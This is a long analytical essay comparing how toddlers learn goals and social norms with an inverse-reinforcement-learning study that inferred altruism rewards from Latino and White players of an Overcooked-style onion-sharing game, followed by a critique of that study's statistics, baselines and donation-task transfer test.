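The finding has held up better than the explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that features such as the blanket distracted the infants. When the researchers changed how conspicuous the surroundings were, they found the opposite of what rational imitation predicts.

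Other researchers suggested that infants copy movements they can match with their own bodies, and that a 14-month-old needs both hands on the table to lean forward. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports an experiment that tested this. Infants copied the head movement most when the woman's hands were down on the table, even if each hand was on a ball. The experiment also found no sign of rational inference. Bekkering, one of the three original authors, later came to favour an explanation based on posture too. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the results behind his newer account can also be explained in other ways.

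A simpler test also counted against the rational account. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, infants of the same age watched a woman with free hands hit a cup with her elbow. If the rational account were right, they would have concluded that the elbow had some advantage and used their own, but they used their hands. The forehead experiment is therefore poor evidence that 14-month-olds think about other people's reasons.

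### Planning in reverse

Adults do seem to reason in this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, built a model of an observer who assumes that people usually, though not always, choose actions that serve their goals. This is much the same assumption as the choice rule in maximum-entropy IRL. The observer then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

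P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act as she did. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose a cook from Group A, which cooked 80% of its onions and shared 20%, picks one up and walks past her pot. Suppose also that a cook heading for the pot would do this 5% of the time, and a cook heading for the bridge 95% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the pot and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for the bridge. The probability that she is about to share has risen from 20% to 0.19/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 83%.

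Now suppose that a counter forces every cook to walk past the pot wherever she is going. The same walk is equally likely under both goals, so the probability of sharing stays at 20%. On the rational account of the forehead experiment, the blanket works like the counter because it removes the woman's choice, so the infant can no longer learn anything about the advantages of her odd movement from seeing her make it.

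Baker and colleagues showed adults simple animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several possible goals. The adults' guesses about the goal closely matched the model's. The approach resembles IRL, but uses a short list of possible goals instead of a reward function with adjustable weights. This match does not show that toddlers, or even adults, do anything like this calculation in their heads.

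Toddlers consider what else a person could have chosen. When an adult takes six dull toys from a jar that contains nothing else and then asks for a toy, 22-month-olds tend to offer her a different kind. If most of the toys in the jar were more interesting, they tend to give her another dull one, apparently because they think she likes them. The adult made the same six choices in both cases, and only the alternatives changed. IRL similarly scores each action against the other actions open to the demonstrator.

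However, working out what somebody wants is different from coming to want it oneself. An infant in the fruit experiment could tell that the man wanted the grape. If she had adopted his goal as an IRL agent adopts its demonstrator's reward function, she would have valued having the grape and kept it. Instead, she gave it to him. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) discusses this problem for robots. If a robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for the owner, not start wanting coffee itself.

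The onion-soup agents avoid this problem because they take the demonstrator's place in the kitchen. They learn from people who could give help, then act in the same role. The infants instead inferred the wishes of a person who needed help. Something else, perhaps an existing interest in other people, led them to act on what they inferred.

### "Caught" or "taught"

In his interview with Sergay, Meltzoff qualifies his claim that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". He accepts that parents have to teach a child explicitly not to put a finger in an electric socket, and that they may teach a two- or three-year-old how to greet a stranger. But he thinks altruism arises without such lessons, when an inborn sense that other people are "like me" combines with everyday social contact.

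Several experiments support him. Schuhmacher, Köster and Kärtner (2019) found that 16-month-olds helped more after an adult had modelled helping. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) found that encouragement from parents made no difference to young children's helping. In a 2008 experiment, they found that 20-month-olds who had received a material reward for helping were less likely to help afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents build up altruism by rewarding it. Children can also pick up undesirable attitudes by observing adults. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which children acquired implicit racial biases this way.

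The experiment shows that toddlers can help without instruction or praise, but not that they usually learn without them. The man with the fruit deliberately withheld his thanks, which few families do. Barragan's own account of family life includes deliberate teaching. *Psychology researcher probes the early seeds of childhood social values* (Rodiles, 2026), an article about his latest project, quotes him as saying that grandparents often feel it is "their duty to promote moral values". It also reports his earlier finding that children aged four to seven shared more stickers if their caregivers scored highly on empathy. The children may have copied their caregivers' kindness, but empathetic caregivers may also talk more about sharing, and some also passed on their genes to the children. The new project, which runs until December 2027, will include interviews with parents, grandparents and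 other caregivers in Mexico, and may clarify how much they rely on talking.

"Caught" also covers more than one kind of learning. In one of Meltzoff's control groups in 1995, an adult did pointless things with the objects, such as pushing inwards on the dumbbell or sliding a loop along the top of a screen. Nine of the ten toddlers in this group copied at least one of these acts, compared with two of the 30 in the other groups. This looks more like behavioural cloning than like inferring a goal. Such copying may be sensible, because bowing and shaking hands have no visible practical purpose, and a child who copied only useful actions would not learn these greetings.

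Children are also selective about whom they copy. Fourteen-month-olds copy a new action more often from an adult who has just used familiar objects competently than from one who has misused them. An IRL program usually gives every recording the same weight unless a researcher changes the weights.

The biggest difference appears when someone else breaks a rule. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught young children a simple game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. Three-year-olds objected, often saying what the puppet was or was not supposed to do. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once, without being taught a rule, also protested when a puppet did it differently.

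That result supports Meltzoff, since the children had picked up a supposed norm just by watching. It also shows that they had learned that others ought to behave in the same way, which the onion-soup agents do not represent. Those agents' reward function only ranks courses of action for the agent itself. Three-year-olds are also quick to treat what one person happened to do as what everyone should do, which is an extreme case of mistaking a descriptive norm for an injunctive one.

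### When sharing starts to follow local norms

If children absorb their community's norms about generosity very early, toddlers in generous societies should already be more generous than toddlers elsewhere. In *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior across Diverse Societies*, House and colleagues (2013) tested when such differences appear by comparing 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including foragers, herders, small-scale farmers and city dwellers.

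In one task, the participant could take two rewards, or take one and let somebody else have the other. Young children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as older children began to behave more like the adults around them. In a second task, the participant got the same reward either way and decided only whether the other person got one too. In this task, children became more generous with age, and the societies differed little.

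Culture therefore seems to matter most when children must give something up, but its effect becomes clear only after several years. This is another reason not to conclude much from the ten or so Asian and Latino infants in Seattle. Family background may affect helping at 19 months, perhaps through how relatives treat the child, even if the child has not learned a community norm about giving things up. The late effect of culture also makes adults a sensible choice as demonstrators for a program meant to learn a community's level of altruism.

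House and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development*, later studied eight societies to look for an explanation. Adults' generosity matched what other members of their society judged to be right. The researchers also told children which choice was right, and the children's willingness to follow that norm grew in middle childhood, at about the age when differences between societies appeared. This suggests that children come to follow injunctive norms, which are shared judgments of what is right, and that they learn them partly from what people say, though it doesn't prove that children learn generosity mainly from being told.

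### The child and the algorithm

An IRL program relies on someone else's choice of features. Oliveira and colleagues described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, including the agent's position and direction, whether there was an onion on the bridge, and whether the other cook had one. They chose these features by judgement and adjusted them after seeing the training results. A toddler has to discover for herself that an outstretched arm matters and a blanket does not. If Beisert and colleagues are right, 14-month-olds sometimes get this wrong.

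The list also omits requests for help, which mattered a great deal to the infants. In the onion game, the disadvantaged cook called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, but no feature recorded the call. The agent could therefore learn that onions tended to end up with the other cook, but not that people gave them in response to a request. In the fruit experiment, the two groups differed only in whether the man reached for the fruit, and his reaching raised the share of infants who gave fruit from 2% to 48%.

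Children also learn by taking part, finding out what happens when they receive help, refuse to share or fight with siblings. Oliveira and colleagues describe their goal as learning from observation and interaction, as children do, but their agents learned only from recordings of the game's first round. During training, the program also ran its own policies in a simulated kitchen to compare them with the recorded behaviour, but nobody in the simulation could respond with thanks or complaints.

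The recordings also contain no approval or disapproval from other members of the group. The fruit experiment left out approval too, but its infants had already experienced it during their first 19 months.

The amount of data is harder to compare. The program learned from 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it down, and 476 of these ended in sharing. Meltzoff's toddlers needed to see an adult fail only three times, over about 20 seconds, to work out what the adult wanted to do with a dumbbell. But all of the program's training data came from five hours of play, in 300 one-minute rounds. A toddler has already spent thousands of waking hours around people, and children may need years more before their willingness to give up something for others resembles that of the adults they live with.

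Children and IRL programs are most alike in how they learn goals. Both use behaviour as evidence of what people are trying to achieve, and both can apply what they infer to new situations. They are much less alike in how they learn norms, because children learn these partly from instructions, reactions and their own attempts to correct other people. An IRL agent could learn norms more as children do if its data included praise, complaints and explicit statements of what is right. But the more it relied on these, the more its values would be taught as well as picked up from observation.

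## The onion-soup game: two groups, two learned rewards

Oliveira and colleagues first described their experiment in a preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), and published the final version in PLOS One in December 2025. The preprint's subtitle refers to "human value systems", and the final version's to "altruistic cultural values", which fits the experiment better. The researchers wanted to know whether a program could learn, from recordings of two groups playing a game, that one group gives away more onions than the other.

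### Two unequal kitchens

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already used such a version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to study how well AI agents work with people. In their game, every player receives the points for every soup, so passing an onion to a partner is good teamwork. Oliveira and colleagues scored each cook separately, so passing an onion became a gift to the other cook.

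Two cooks work next to each other, and neither can enter the other's kitchen. To make a soup, a cook puts three onions in the pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. Onions never run out. The left-hand cook keeps them near the stove, but the right-hand cook has to walk to the far end of the kitchen to get them. Either cook can leave an onion for the other on the bridge between the two kitchens, but this takes time the giver could have spent making soup.

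Before the game, participants had to show in a tutorial that they could move around, carry ingredients and deliver a soup. They then played three 60-second rounds, with both scores and the remaining time on the screen. The other cook was a bot, though participants believed it was a person.

| Round | The participant's kitchen | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (short walk) | Cooked on the right and called for help whenever it passed the bridge without an onion |
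| 2 | Right (long walk) | Cooked on the left and either put onions on the bridge or never shared, depending on random assignment |
| 3 | Left (short walk) | The same as in Round 1 |

Participants received a flat fee, about $2 for ten minutes on the main recruitment platform, regardless of how many soups they delivered, so generosity reduced their points but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the difference between the groups.

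### What the players did

In Round 1, the 110 Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and the 190 White participants shared 0.14. An analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, showed that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the groups did not differ (F = 11.81, P < 0.001).

The groups still overlap heavily. The standard deviations are 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, each larger than the group's average. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, many players in both groups must have shared little or nothing while a minority shared a lot. The reported F value implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation between players.

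Men also shared more than women in Round 1, and Oliveira and colleagues report that this effect was twice as large as the cultural one. The White group had a much higher proportion of women, but the researchers say the cultural difference remained significant when they controlled for gender, age and political orientation.

By Round 3 the difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant, and the bot's behaviour in Round 2 mattered more. Participants whom the bot had helped at least doubled their sharing between Rounds 1 and 3 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), while the others shared about as much as before (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). The researchers tested these two sets of participants separately instead of comparing their changes directly, but the results differ so much that a direct comparison would very probably show a difference too.

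The program assigned the bots at random, so this is the study's best evidence about what causes people to share. Receiving an onion was enough to make people more generous, but experiencing the long walk apparently was not, since both halves had just spent a minute on the disadvantaged side.

This result also makes it less clear that the program learned a value. Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as much as White participants in Round 1, but one minute of being helped changed people's sharing by a larger factor. Oliveira and colleagues sensibly trained their agents only on Round 1, before the bot's behaviour could affect anyone. A program trained on Round 3, only two minutes later, might have inferred noticeably different rewards from the same people.

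### From carried onions to a reward

The researchers assumed that the groups would differ most in what players did after picking up an onion. They therefore trained the program only on the 2,958 short onion-carrying sequences, about ten per player. They also removed the moments when the player stood still, so the program could not learn from hesitation.

Players left 476 of these onions, or 16%, on the bridge, which is hard to reconcile with the averages above. The other 2,482 onions could have made at most 827 soups, so participants shared at least 0.58 onions per soup overall, more than twice the Latino average. Some players may have given away onions without finishing any soup, and so have no meaningful ratio. Oliveira and colleagues do not explain the gap. They also do not report how many of the 476 onions each group shared, so readers cannot tell how different the two groups' training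 data were.

They sorted the sequences by outcome into an altruistic and a non-altruistic dataset, and by the player's group into a Latino and a White one, so each sequence belongs to two datasets. Elsewhere the article attributes the altruistic and non-altruistic behaviour to "agents" instead of participants, so the origin of those two datasets is not entirely clear. They did not correct for gender when sorting by group, so the agents learned from the raw difference between the groups.

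The program saw each moment of the game as 18 numbers:

| Feature | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Agent's position relative to the onion store | 2 |
| Agent's position relative to the bridge | 2 |
| Agent's position relative to the stove | 2 |
| Direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| Agent's place on the shortest path to the stove, with an onion in hand | 4 |
| Onion on the bridge (yes or no) | 1 |
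| Onions in the pot (yes or no) | 1 |
| Agent has an onion (yes or no) | 1 |
| Other cook has an onion (yes or no) | 1 |

The list treats cooking and sharing slightly differently, with four numbers that track the agent's progress towards its own stove and none that track its walk to the bridge. The program also could not distinguish a pot with one onion from a pot with two, although a player has more reason to keep an onion when the soup needs only one more.

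A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. In the kitchen solved by hand, the reward was a weighted sum, in which holding an onion is worth the same wherever the cook stands. The network can make it worth more beside the pot than beside the onion store. It first combines the 18 inputs into 200 intermediate values:

reward = v · ELU(W**f** + b) + c

Here **f** is the list of features, and W, b, v and c contain the roughly 4,000 numbers that training adjusts. ELU (exponential linear unit) leaves positive values unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0. Without ELU, the two layers would reduce to an ordinary weighted sum of the features.

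Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to train a network like this. Oliveira and colleagues adapted their method into the following loop:

1. The program starts with arbitrary weights, which give every state some reward.
2. It trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. For this it uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. It finds good training settings by running several copies at once and replacing the weakest with altered versions of the strongest.
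3. It works out how often an agent with this policy would visit each state.
4. It subtracts those visits from the players' visits to the same states.
5. It changes the weights to raise the reward where the players went more often than the agent and lower it where they went less often. Then it returns to step 2.

The correction in step 5 has the same "observed minus predicted" form as in the kitchen solved by hand:

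gradient = (players' visits − agent's visits) × (effect of each weight on the reward)

Suppose the players stand at the bridge with an onion in 16 of every 100 sequences, and the agent does so in only 5. The difference is +0.11, so the program raises the reward for that state. The network uses the same weights for every state, so the reward also rises in similar states, such as one step before the bridge. This lets the network learn about a whole kitchen from limited data, but it can also spread the reward to states the players never showed any wish to be in.

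The loop differs from the original in how it computes the policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues computed the partly random policy that maximum-entropy IRL assumes, whereas PPO trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. PPO's policies can stay partly random, but how random they are depends on the training settings, not on the players. This matters because a policy that strictly maximises reward cannot share one onion in six from the same state.

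Oliveira and colleagues evaluated each reward function by the mean squared error between the states the agent passed through and those people passed through. They do not report these errors, so it is unclear how closely any agent played like the people it learned from.

### The sharing ratio

Instead of the errors, Oliveira and colleagues report a number that they call the sharing ratio. It compares how much reward a learned reward function gives to a trip that ends at the bridge with how much it gives to a trip that ends at the pot:

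sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

Before averaging, they rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. In the following invented example, both trips take four steps and begin with the agent carrying an onion away from the store.

| Trip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
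|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Sharing, if the agent values it a little | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Sharing, if the agent does not value it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.15 |

The agent that values sharing a little has a ratio of 0.35/0.60, or 0.58. The agent that does not value sharing still has a ratio of 0.25, because it earns some reward for holding an onion and leaving the store, which it must do whether it cooks or shares. The agent trained on no sharing scored above zero in the experiment for the same reason. The fully altruistic agent likewise gets some reward from cooking trips.

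As expected, the agent trained on pure sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained on no sharing. If the method works at all, the two extreme agents should end up at the extremes, so the only real uncertainty was which of the two middle agents would have the higher ratio. Chance alone would put those two in the expected order half the time, which makes the result weaker evidence than it would be if all 24 possible orders were equally likely.

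The ratio is also hard to interpret. Oliveira and colleagues say it indicates how much more rewarding a group considers sharing than cooking, but a ratio of 0.5 would not mean the group thinks sharing is worth half as much. The rescaling makes the ratio depend on the lowest and highest rewards, which may have little to do with generosity. Dividing by the number of steps also removes much of the disadvantage of a long walk, even though time is what the players gave up when they shared.

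Above all, the ratio describes a reward function, not an agent's behaviour. The University of Washington release says that the Latino-trained agent "gave away more onions than the other agent". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), a feature from the same university, Meltzoff likewise says that the trained AI played the participants' game and was more generous if it had learned from the Latino or altruistic data. This may well be true, but the research article doesn't report how many onions any agent gave away. The supplement shows one example trip for each group's agent, in which the Latino-trained agent leaves its onion on the bridge and the White-trained agent puts its onion in the pot. Since both groups of people mostly cooked, the researchers could presumably have found a trip in which the Latino-trained agent cooked too, if it played at all like the people it learned from.

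### Three features that people can read

Oliveira and colleagues argue that one advantage of an inferred reward is that people can inspect it. They picked out three of the features that were most relevant to comparing the groups:

- Both agents placed a high value on having onions in their own pot, which reflects the goal of the game.
- The Latino-trained agent placed a higher value on there being an onion on the bridge.
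- It also placed a higher value on the other cook holding an onion. If an onion in the agent's own pot is worth 1, this was worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 to the White-trained one.

These numbers are much easier to understand than 4,000 network weights, and an auditor who found a negative value for the other cook's onion would know that something had gone wrong. But a network with a hidden layer has no single value for a feature, because the effect of each input depends on the others. The researchers used a network because holding an onion can be valuable in one place and worthless in another. They do not explain how they reduced these varying effects to one number per feature.

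The donation test relies heavily on the value learned for the other cook holding an onion, which is especially hard to interpret because of how the researchers cut up the recordings. Each sequence ended when the player put the onion down, before the bot could pick it up. If the bot was holding an onion during a sequence, it had either collected an earlier gift or taken one from its own store, and the feature does not distinguish between the two. Latino participants gave more, so their sequences probably contained more moments when the bot was carrying a gift, which could have raised the learned value. But no sequence directly showed that leaving an onion on the bridge leads to the other cook having one.

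### Six new kitchens

The researchers then tested the learned reward functions in six new layouts without further training. They moved the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters to change how much effort sharing required. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one.

The Latino-trained agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White-trained agent in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three where sharing required the shorter trip. This broadly resembles the effect of moving the bridge closer in the kitchen solved by hand.

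A learned reward can therefore be used in a kitchen where the program has seen nobody cook, and the difference between the groups persists there. This matters because a network can easily learn something that works only in one room, such as a reward for standing on a particular square. But no participants played in the new kitchens, so the test does not show how well the rewards predict people's behaviour there. It is unknown whether Latino players would still share more when the bridge is far away, or whether the agents' ratios rise and fall with people's actual sharing.

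The same two reward functions are used in all six layouts, so the results are not six independent confirmations. If the Latino-trained function assigns a higher value to a filled bridge by accident of training, it would probably do so in every kitchen. It is also unclear which trips the researchers averaged to calculate the new ratios, since the trips in the original kitchen came from recordings of participants and no such recordings exist for the others.

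### The agents that are missing

All four agents in the experiment learned through IRL. The researchers report no agent trained on the game's score alone, but they could have predicted most of what such an agent would do. Like the RL agent in the kitchen solved by hand, it would almost certainly never share.

A more useful RL comparison would have been an agent with a hand-written bonus for leaving an onion on the bridge, adjusted to match each group's sharing as closely as possible. If that one number worked as well as a network with 4,000 weights, IRL would have saved the designer very little work in this game. Otherwise, the comparison would have shown what the network had learned beyond a general reward for sharing.

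The lack of a behavioural clone for comparison is a bigger gap. Oliveira and colleagues grant that supervised copying of each group would also produce an agent that reflects the group's average behaviour, much like their own result on the sharing ratio. The order of the four agents is therefore not evidence that IRL works better than simple copying. They base their case for IRL on generalisation instead.

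But a clone may be able to generalise too. Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked clones on hand-designed features so that they would generalise better from a small amount of human data. A clone given its position relative to the bridge and the stove could have been tested fairly easily in all six new layouts. It might have done badly, since some of Carroll and colleagues' clones got stuck repeating the same action and needed a random move to free them. If it had, that would have been evidence for IRL.

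Carroll and colleagues ran a fuller set of comparisons. They tested three kinds of agent: agents trained for the score with copies of themselves, clones of human players, and RL agents trained to work with a clone. They used half of their human recordings to train the agents' model of people and the other half to build a stand-in human for testing. When paired with that stand-in, the agents trained with copies of themselves struggled to match even the clones, while the agents trained to work with a clone did better than both. They repeated the training of their RL agents from five random starting points and reported how much the results varied.

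Oliveira and colleagues do not report how much their results varied between training runs, and they do not mention holding back any players for testing. Neural networks trained twice on the same data can end up with different weights, and RL training adds more randomness because it depends on which actions the agent happens to try. The gap between the Latino-trained and White-trained agents might be many times larger than the variation between runs, or it might be smaller. The significance test on the participants does not show which, because it covers only how much people shared, not what the agents learned from them.

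A straightforward way to find out is to shuffle the labels "Latino" and "White" among the 300 participants, train two new agents on the shuffled groups, and repeat this many times to see how often a gap as large as the published one appears. This would take a fair amount of computing time, because each repetition would require solving the whole RL problem many times. But the kitchen is small, and the researchers have made their code and data public.

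## The donation problem: whether the learned value carries over

The six rearranged kitchens still contained onions, a pot and a bridge. Oliveira and colleagues also tested whether an agent could use its learned reward in a task unlike cooking, an ability they call second-order generalisation. They invented a problem in which an agent with some money repeatedly decides whether to give any of it to a poorer agent.

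### Two unequal balances

Each run lasts 100 time steps. The agent that makes the decisions, here called the donor, starts with 5 units of money, and the other agent starts with 2. At every step, both pay expenses of either 1 unit (80% probability) or 2 units (20%). Payday comes every 6, 8 or 10 steps, at random, and brings the donor 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent 2. At each step, the donor gives away 1 unit or nothing.

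The donor roughly breaks even before it gives anything away, because it earns an average salary of 10 units every 8 steps, or 1.25 units a step, and its expenses average 1.2. The other agent has the same expenses but earns only 0.25 units a step. Without donations, it soon uses up its money and has none for most of the run.

### Turning onions into money

The reward network from the kitchen cannot score a bank balance, because it takes inputs such as the agent's position relative to the stove. Oliveira and colleagues therefore renamed two of the kitchen features more broadly by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". In the new problem, an agent has the resource whenever its balance is above zero.

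The researchers kept the values these features had in the kitchen and added a penalty of 1 point for an empty balance. If the penalty applies at every step the donor spends with nothing, the reward for one step is:

reward = w × (other agent has money) + (donor has money) − (donor has no money)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Having money is worth 1 to every donor, so donors differ only in w.

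A rough calculation shows how w affects when the donor should give. Suppose a gift of 1 unit keeps the other agent solvent for one more step, and the donor gets w points for this. Suppose also that, with probability p, the donor later needs that unit and spends one extra step with nothing. It then loses 2 points, one for no longer having money and one for the penalty. The donor gains on average by giving if p is less than w/2.

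| Source of the reward | w | Highest risk at which giving pays |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0% |
| White participants | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Pure sharing | 1 | 50% |

The Latino-trained agent should therefore accept more than three times as much risk as the White-trained one. Without the penalty, all these limits would double, and its size was not learned from anyone's play in the kitchen. Only one number per group carries over from the recordings of 300 people. The researchers wrote the rest of the reward themselves, as a designer would in ordinary RL.

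The new names also hide some differences between the two tasks. Oliveira and colleagues treat onions as an example of a limited resource, but the onion store never ran out. Players who shared onions gave up only time, whereas a donor gives up money and can end up with none. The researchers matched "I have the resource" to onions already in the pot, but "agent has onion", another of the kitchen features, would arguably have been closer. They also left out the value of an onion on the bridge, the feature closest to the act of giving. If they had carried it over as a bonus for each donation, donors might have given even when the other agent had plenty.

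Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that handmade features can introduce bias, and they want future agents to learn general features from many tasks. Even then, "resource" may be too general a category. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that the generosity of Maasai herders in Kenya depended on the kind of resource, how close the recipient was to the giver, and the combination of the two. A single weight for "the resource" cannot represent these differences.

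### What the agents did

The agents learned the new task by Q-learning, over 100,000 practice runs. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to its minimum of 10% over the first 45,000 runs. The step size α started at 0.5 and halved every 5,000 runs, so by then it was below 0.001, and the agents did most of their learning while acting largely at random. Q-learning can learn from random actions, but an agent that gives money away at random seldom builds up a large balance, so it gets less practice at acting with one. The agents saw only the two balances, so they could not tell how soon the next payday would come.

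In 100 test runs, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent. The agents tended to donate when their own balance was high and the other agent had run out of money. Oliveira and colleagues report in their supplement that the Latino-trained agent still donated more often when they doubled the run length to 200 steps and changed the probability of the larger expense to 10% and then to 30%.

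The University of Washington describes the test as a way to see whether the agents had learned "a general set of values for altruism". The agents' order is weak evidence that they had, because it follows almost entirely from the weights.

### Why the order was nearly certain

Let F be the expected number of steps on which the other agent has money, and let G be the expected total of the rest of the reward. Both depend on the donor's policy. The White-trained agent looks for the policy that maximizes aF + G, with a = 0.08. The Latino-trained agent does the same for bF + G, with b = 0.27. Suppose both agents find these policies, and call them A and B respectively.

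Policy A is best for weight a, so it scores at least as well as B under that weight:

aF(A) + G(A) ≥ aF(B) + G(B)

Policy B is best for weight b:

bF(B) + G(B) ≥ bF(A) + G(A)

Adding the two lines cancels G, and rearranging what remains gives:

(b − a) × (F(B) − F(A)) ≥ 0

Since b is greater than a, F(B) cannot be smaller than F(A). The agent with the larger weight keeps the other agent solvent for at least as long.

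This argument applies to any task in which both agents choose from the same set of policies and find the best one for their weight, whatever the length of a run, the expenses or the salaries. The supplement's checks were therefore very unlikely to reverse the order. Varying the penalty or the choice of features would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much the amount of giving depends on decisions the researchers made by hand.

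The proof does not fully determine the experiment's result. It concerns the time the other agent is solvent, and an agent that timed its gifts better could achieve the same solvent time with fewer gifts. The proof also allows a tie, so the experiment shows that the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 is wide enough to change behaviour in this problem. In addition, Q-learning only approximates the best policy. Still, the researchers would have seen the same result if they had entered those two numbers into the program without recruiting any participants.

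A larger weight also helps the other agent only if the feature it multiplies is good for that agent. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an experiment with simulated chefs whose true rewards the researchers knew. They inferred each chef's own reward, then built an AI partner that maximised one chef's inferred reward plus an adjustable multiple of the other's. When the rewards were inferred by MAMQL, a competing method, raising that multiple did not help the other chef and sometimes harmed it. This is hardly a worry when the feature is a bank balance, since having money is better than having none. It would matter more for a value such as respect, where the designer may have picked the wrong feature.

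### What a copied policy could not do

The experiment does show that a reward can be useful in a task with no demonstrations. A behavioural clone trained on the kitchen task chooses among moves such as walking left or putting down an onion, none of which means "donate 1 unit". TU Berlin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list among the benefits of inferring a reward that it can lead to a different policy in a completely different domain.

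Someone could carry over a clone's sharing rate by hand, much as the researchers carried over the weights. A clone that shared 20% of its onions would then donate on 20% of steps, and one that shared 10% would donate on 10%, so the more generous group would still rank first. But these clones would give just as readily when they were down to their last unit or when the other agent had just been paid. The Q-learning agents learned to give at better moments, although no player in the kitchen had ever faced the risk of running out of money. Their timing is a more impressive result than the ranking of the groups, and a better argument for IRL over copying.

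### The same men, a different game

No people played the donation game, so it is unknown whether the agents donate as people from the two groups would. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion and suggest that future research compare the two. They write that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people's choices did not match the agents'. They finished recruiting in September 2022, and the December 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, does not include the donation problem, so they may have devised it after the participants had left.

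They mention a study of Maasai men in Kenya as a reason for caution. For *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (2007), the anthropologist Lee Cronk ran 50 games between anonymous pairs of men. Each man received 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could give any part of his money to the second, and Cronk tripled whatever he gave. The second could then return any part of what he had.

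In half the games, the instructions included one extra sentence: "This is an osotua game." *Osotua* means "umbilical cord", and the Maasai use it for a lasting bond between people who help each other when in need. Partners ask only for what they need, give freely when asked, and don't keep track of what they owe each other.

| Average | Plain instructions | Osotua instructions | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
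| First man's gift, as a share of his stake | 38.0% | 30.8% | 0.11 |
| Second man's return, as a share of what he had | 32.5% | 25.5% | 0.04 |
| Return the first man expected | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings | 0.055 |

So the men gave less when the instructions invoked their own tradition of generosity. The evidence for each of these differences is modest. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in one direction, and the more usual two-tailed p-values would be twice as large. Cronk also gave the plain instructions to the first 25 men who arrived each day and the osotua instructions to the next 25, instead of assigning the men at random.

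The osotua instructions also changed how the amounts were related. With the plain instructions, men who gave more expected more back, as investors would. That link was weaker with the osotua instructions, and the second man tended to return a larger share when he had received less. Cronk thinks the osotua sentence moved the men from investing towards giving only what was genuinely needed, and he concludes that the lower gifts did not reflect less trust.

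An IRL program given only the balances and gifts would miss this. It would probably infer a lower weight on the other man's money from the osotua games, and that weight would predict a less generous donor in the donation problem. But the other agent in the donation problem is nearly always short of money, which is when an osotua partner ought to give. The same men might therefore give more there than a program trained on either version of the trust game would predict.

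Players can also bring their own frame to a game. Cronk describes research by Jean Ensminger in which Orma people in Kenya recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as *harambee*, the local practice of raising money for community projects. Ensminger suggests that this made them more comfortable and trusting. *Cooperation in Context* (Gerkey, 2022) reports on a similar game in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. Describing the game in terms of local fishing and herding collectives changed how people's contributions related to what they expected from others.

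There is some evidence on the other side. *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich's comparison of 15 small-scale societies, reports that play in economic games often seemed to reflect how people treated each other in everyday life. If so, games can reveal something real about a community. But two games may remind players of different parts of everyday life. A video game about a struggling cook who keeps calling for help may remind someone of helping a colleague, whereas a stranger's shrinking bank balance may remind them of lending money or paying tax. Even within the onion-soup game, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant by Round 3.

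### How to test the transfer

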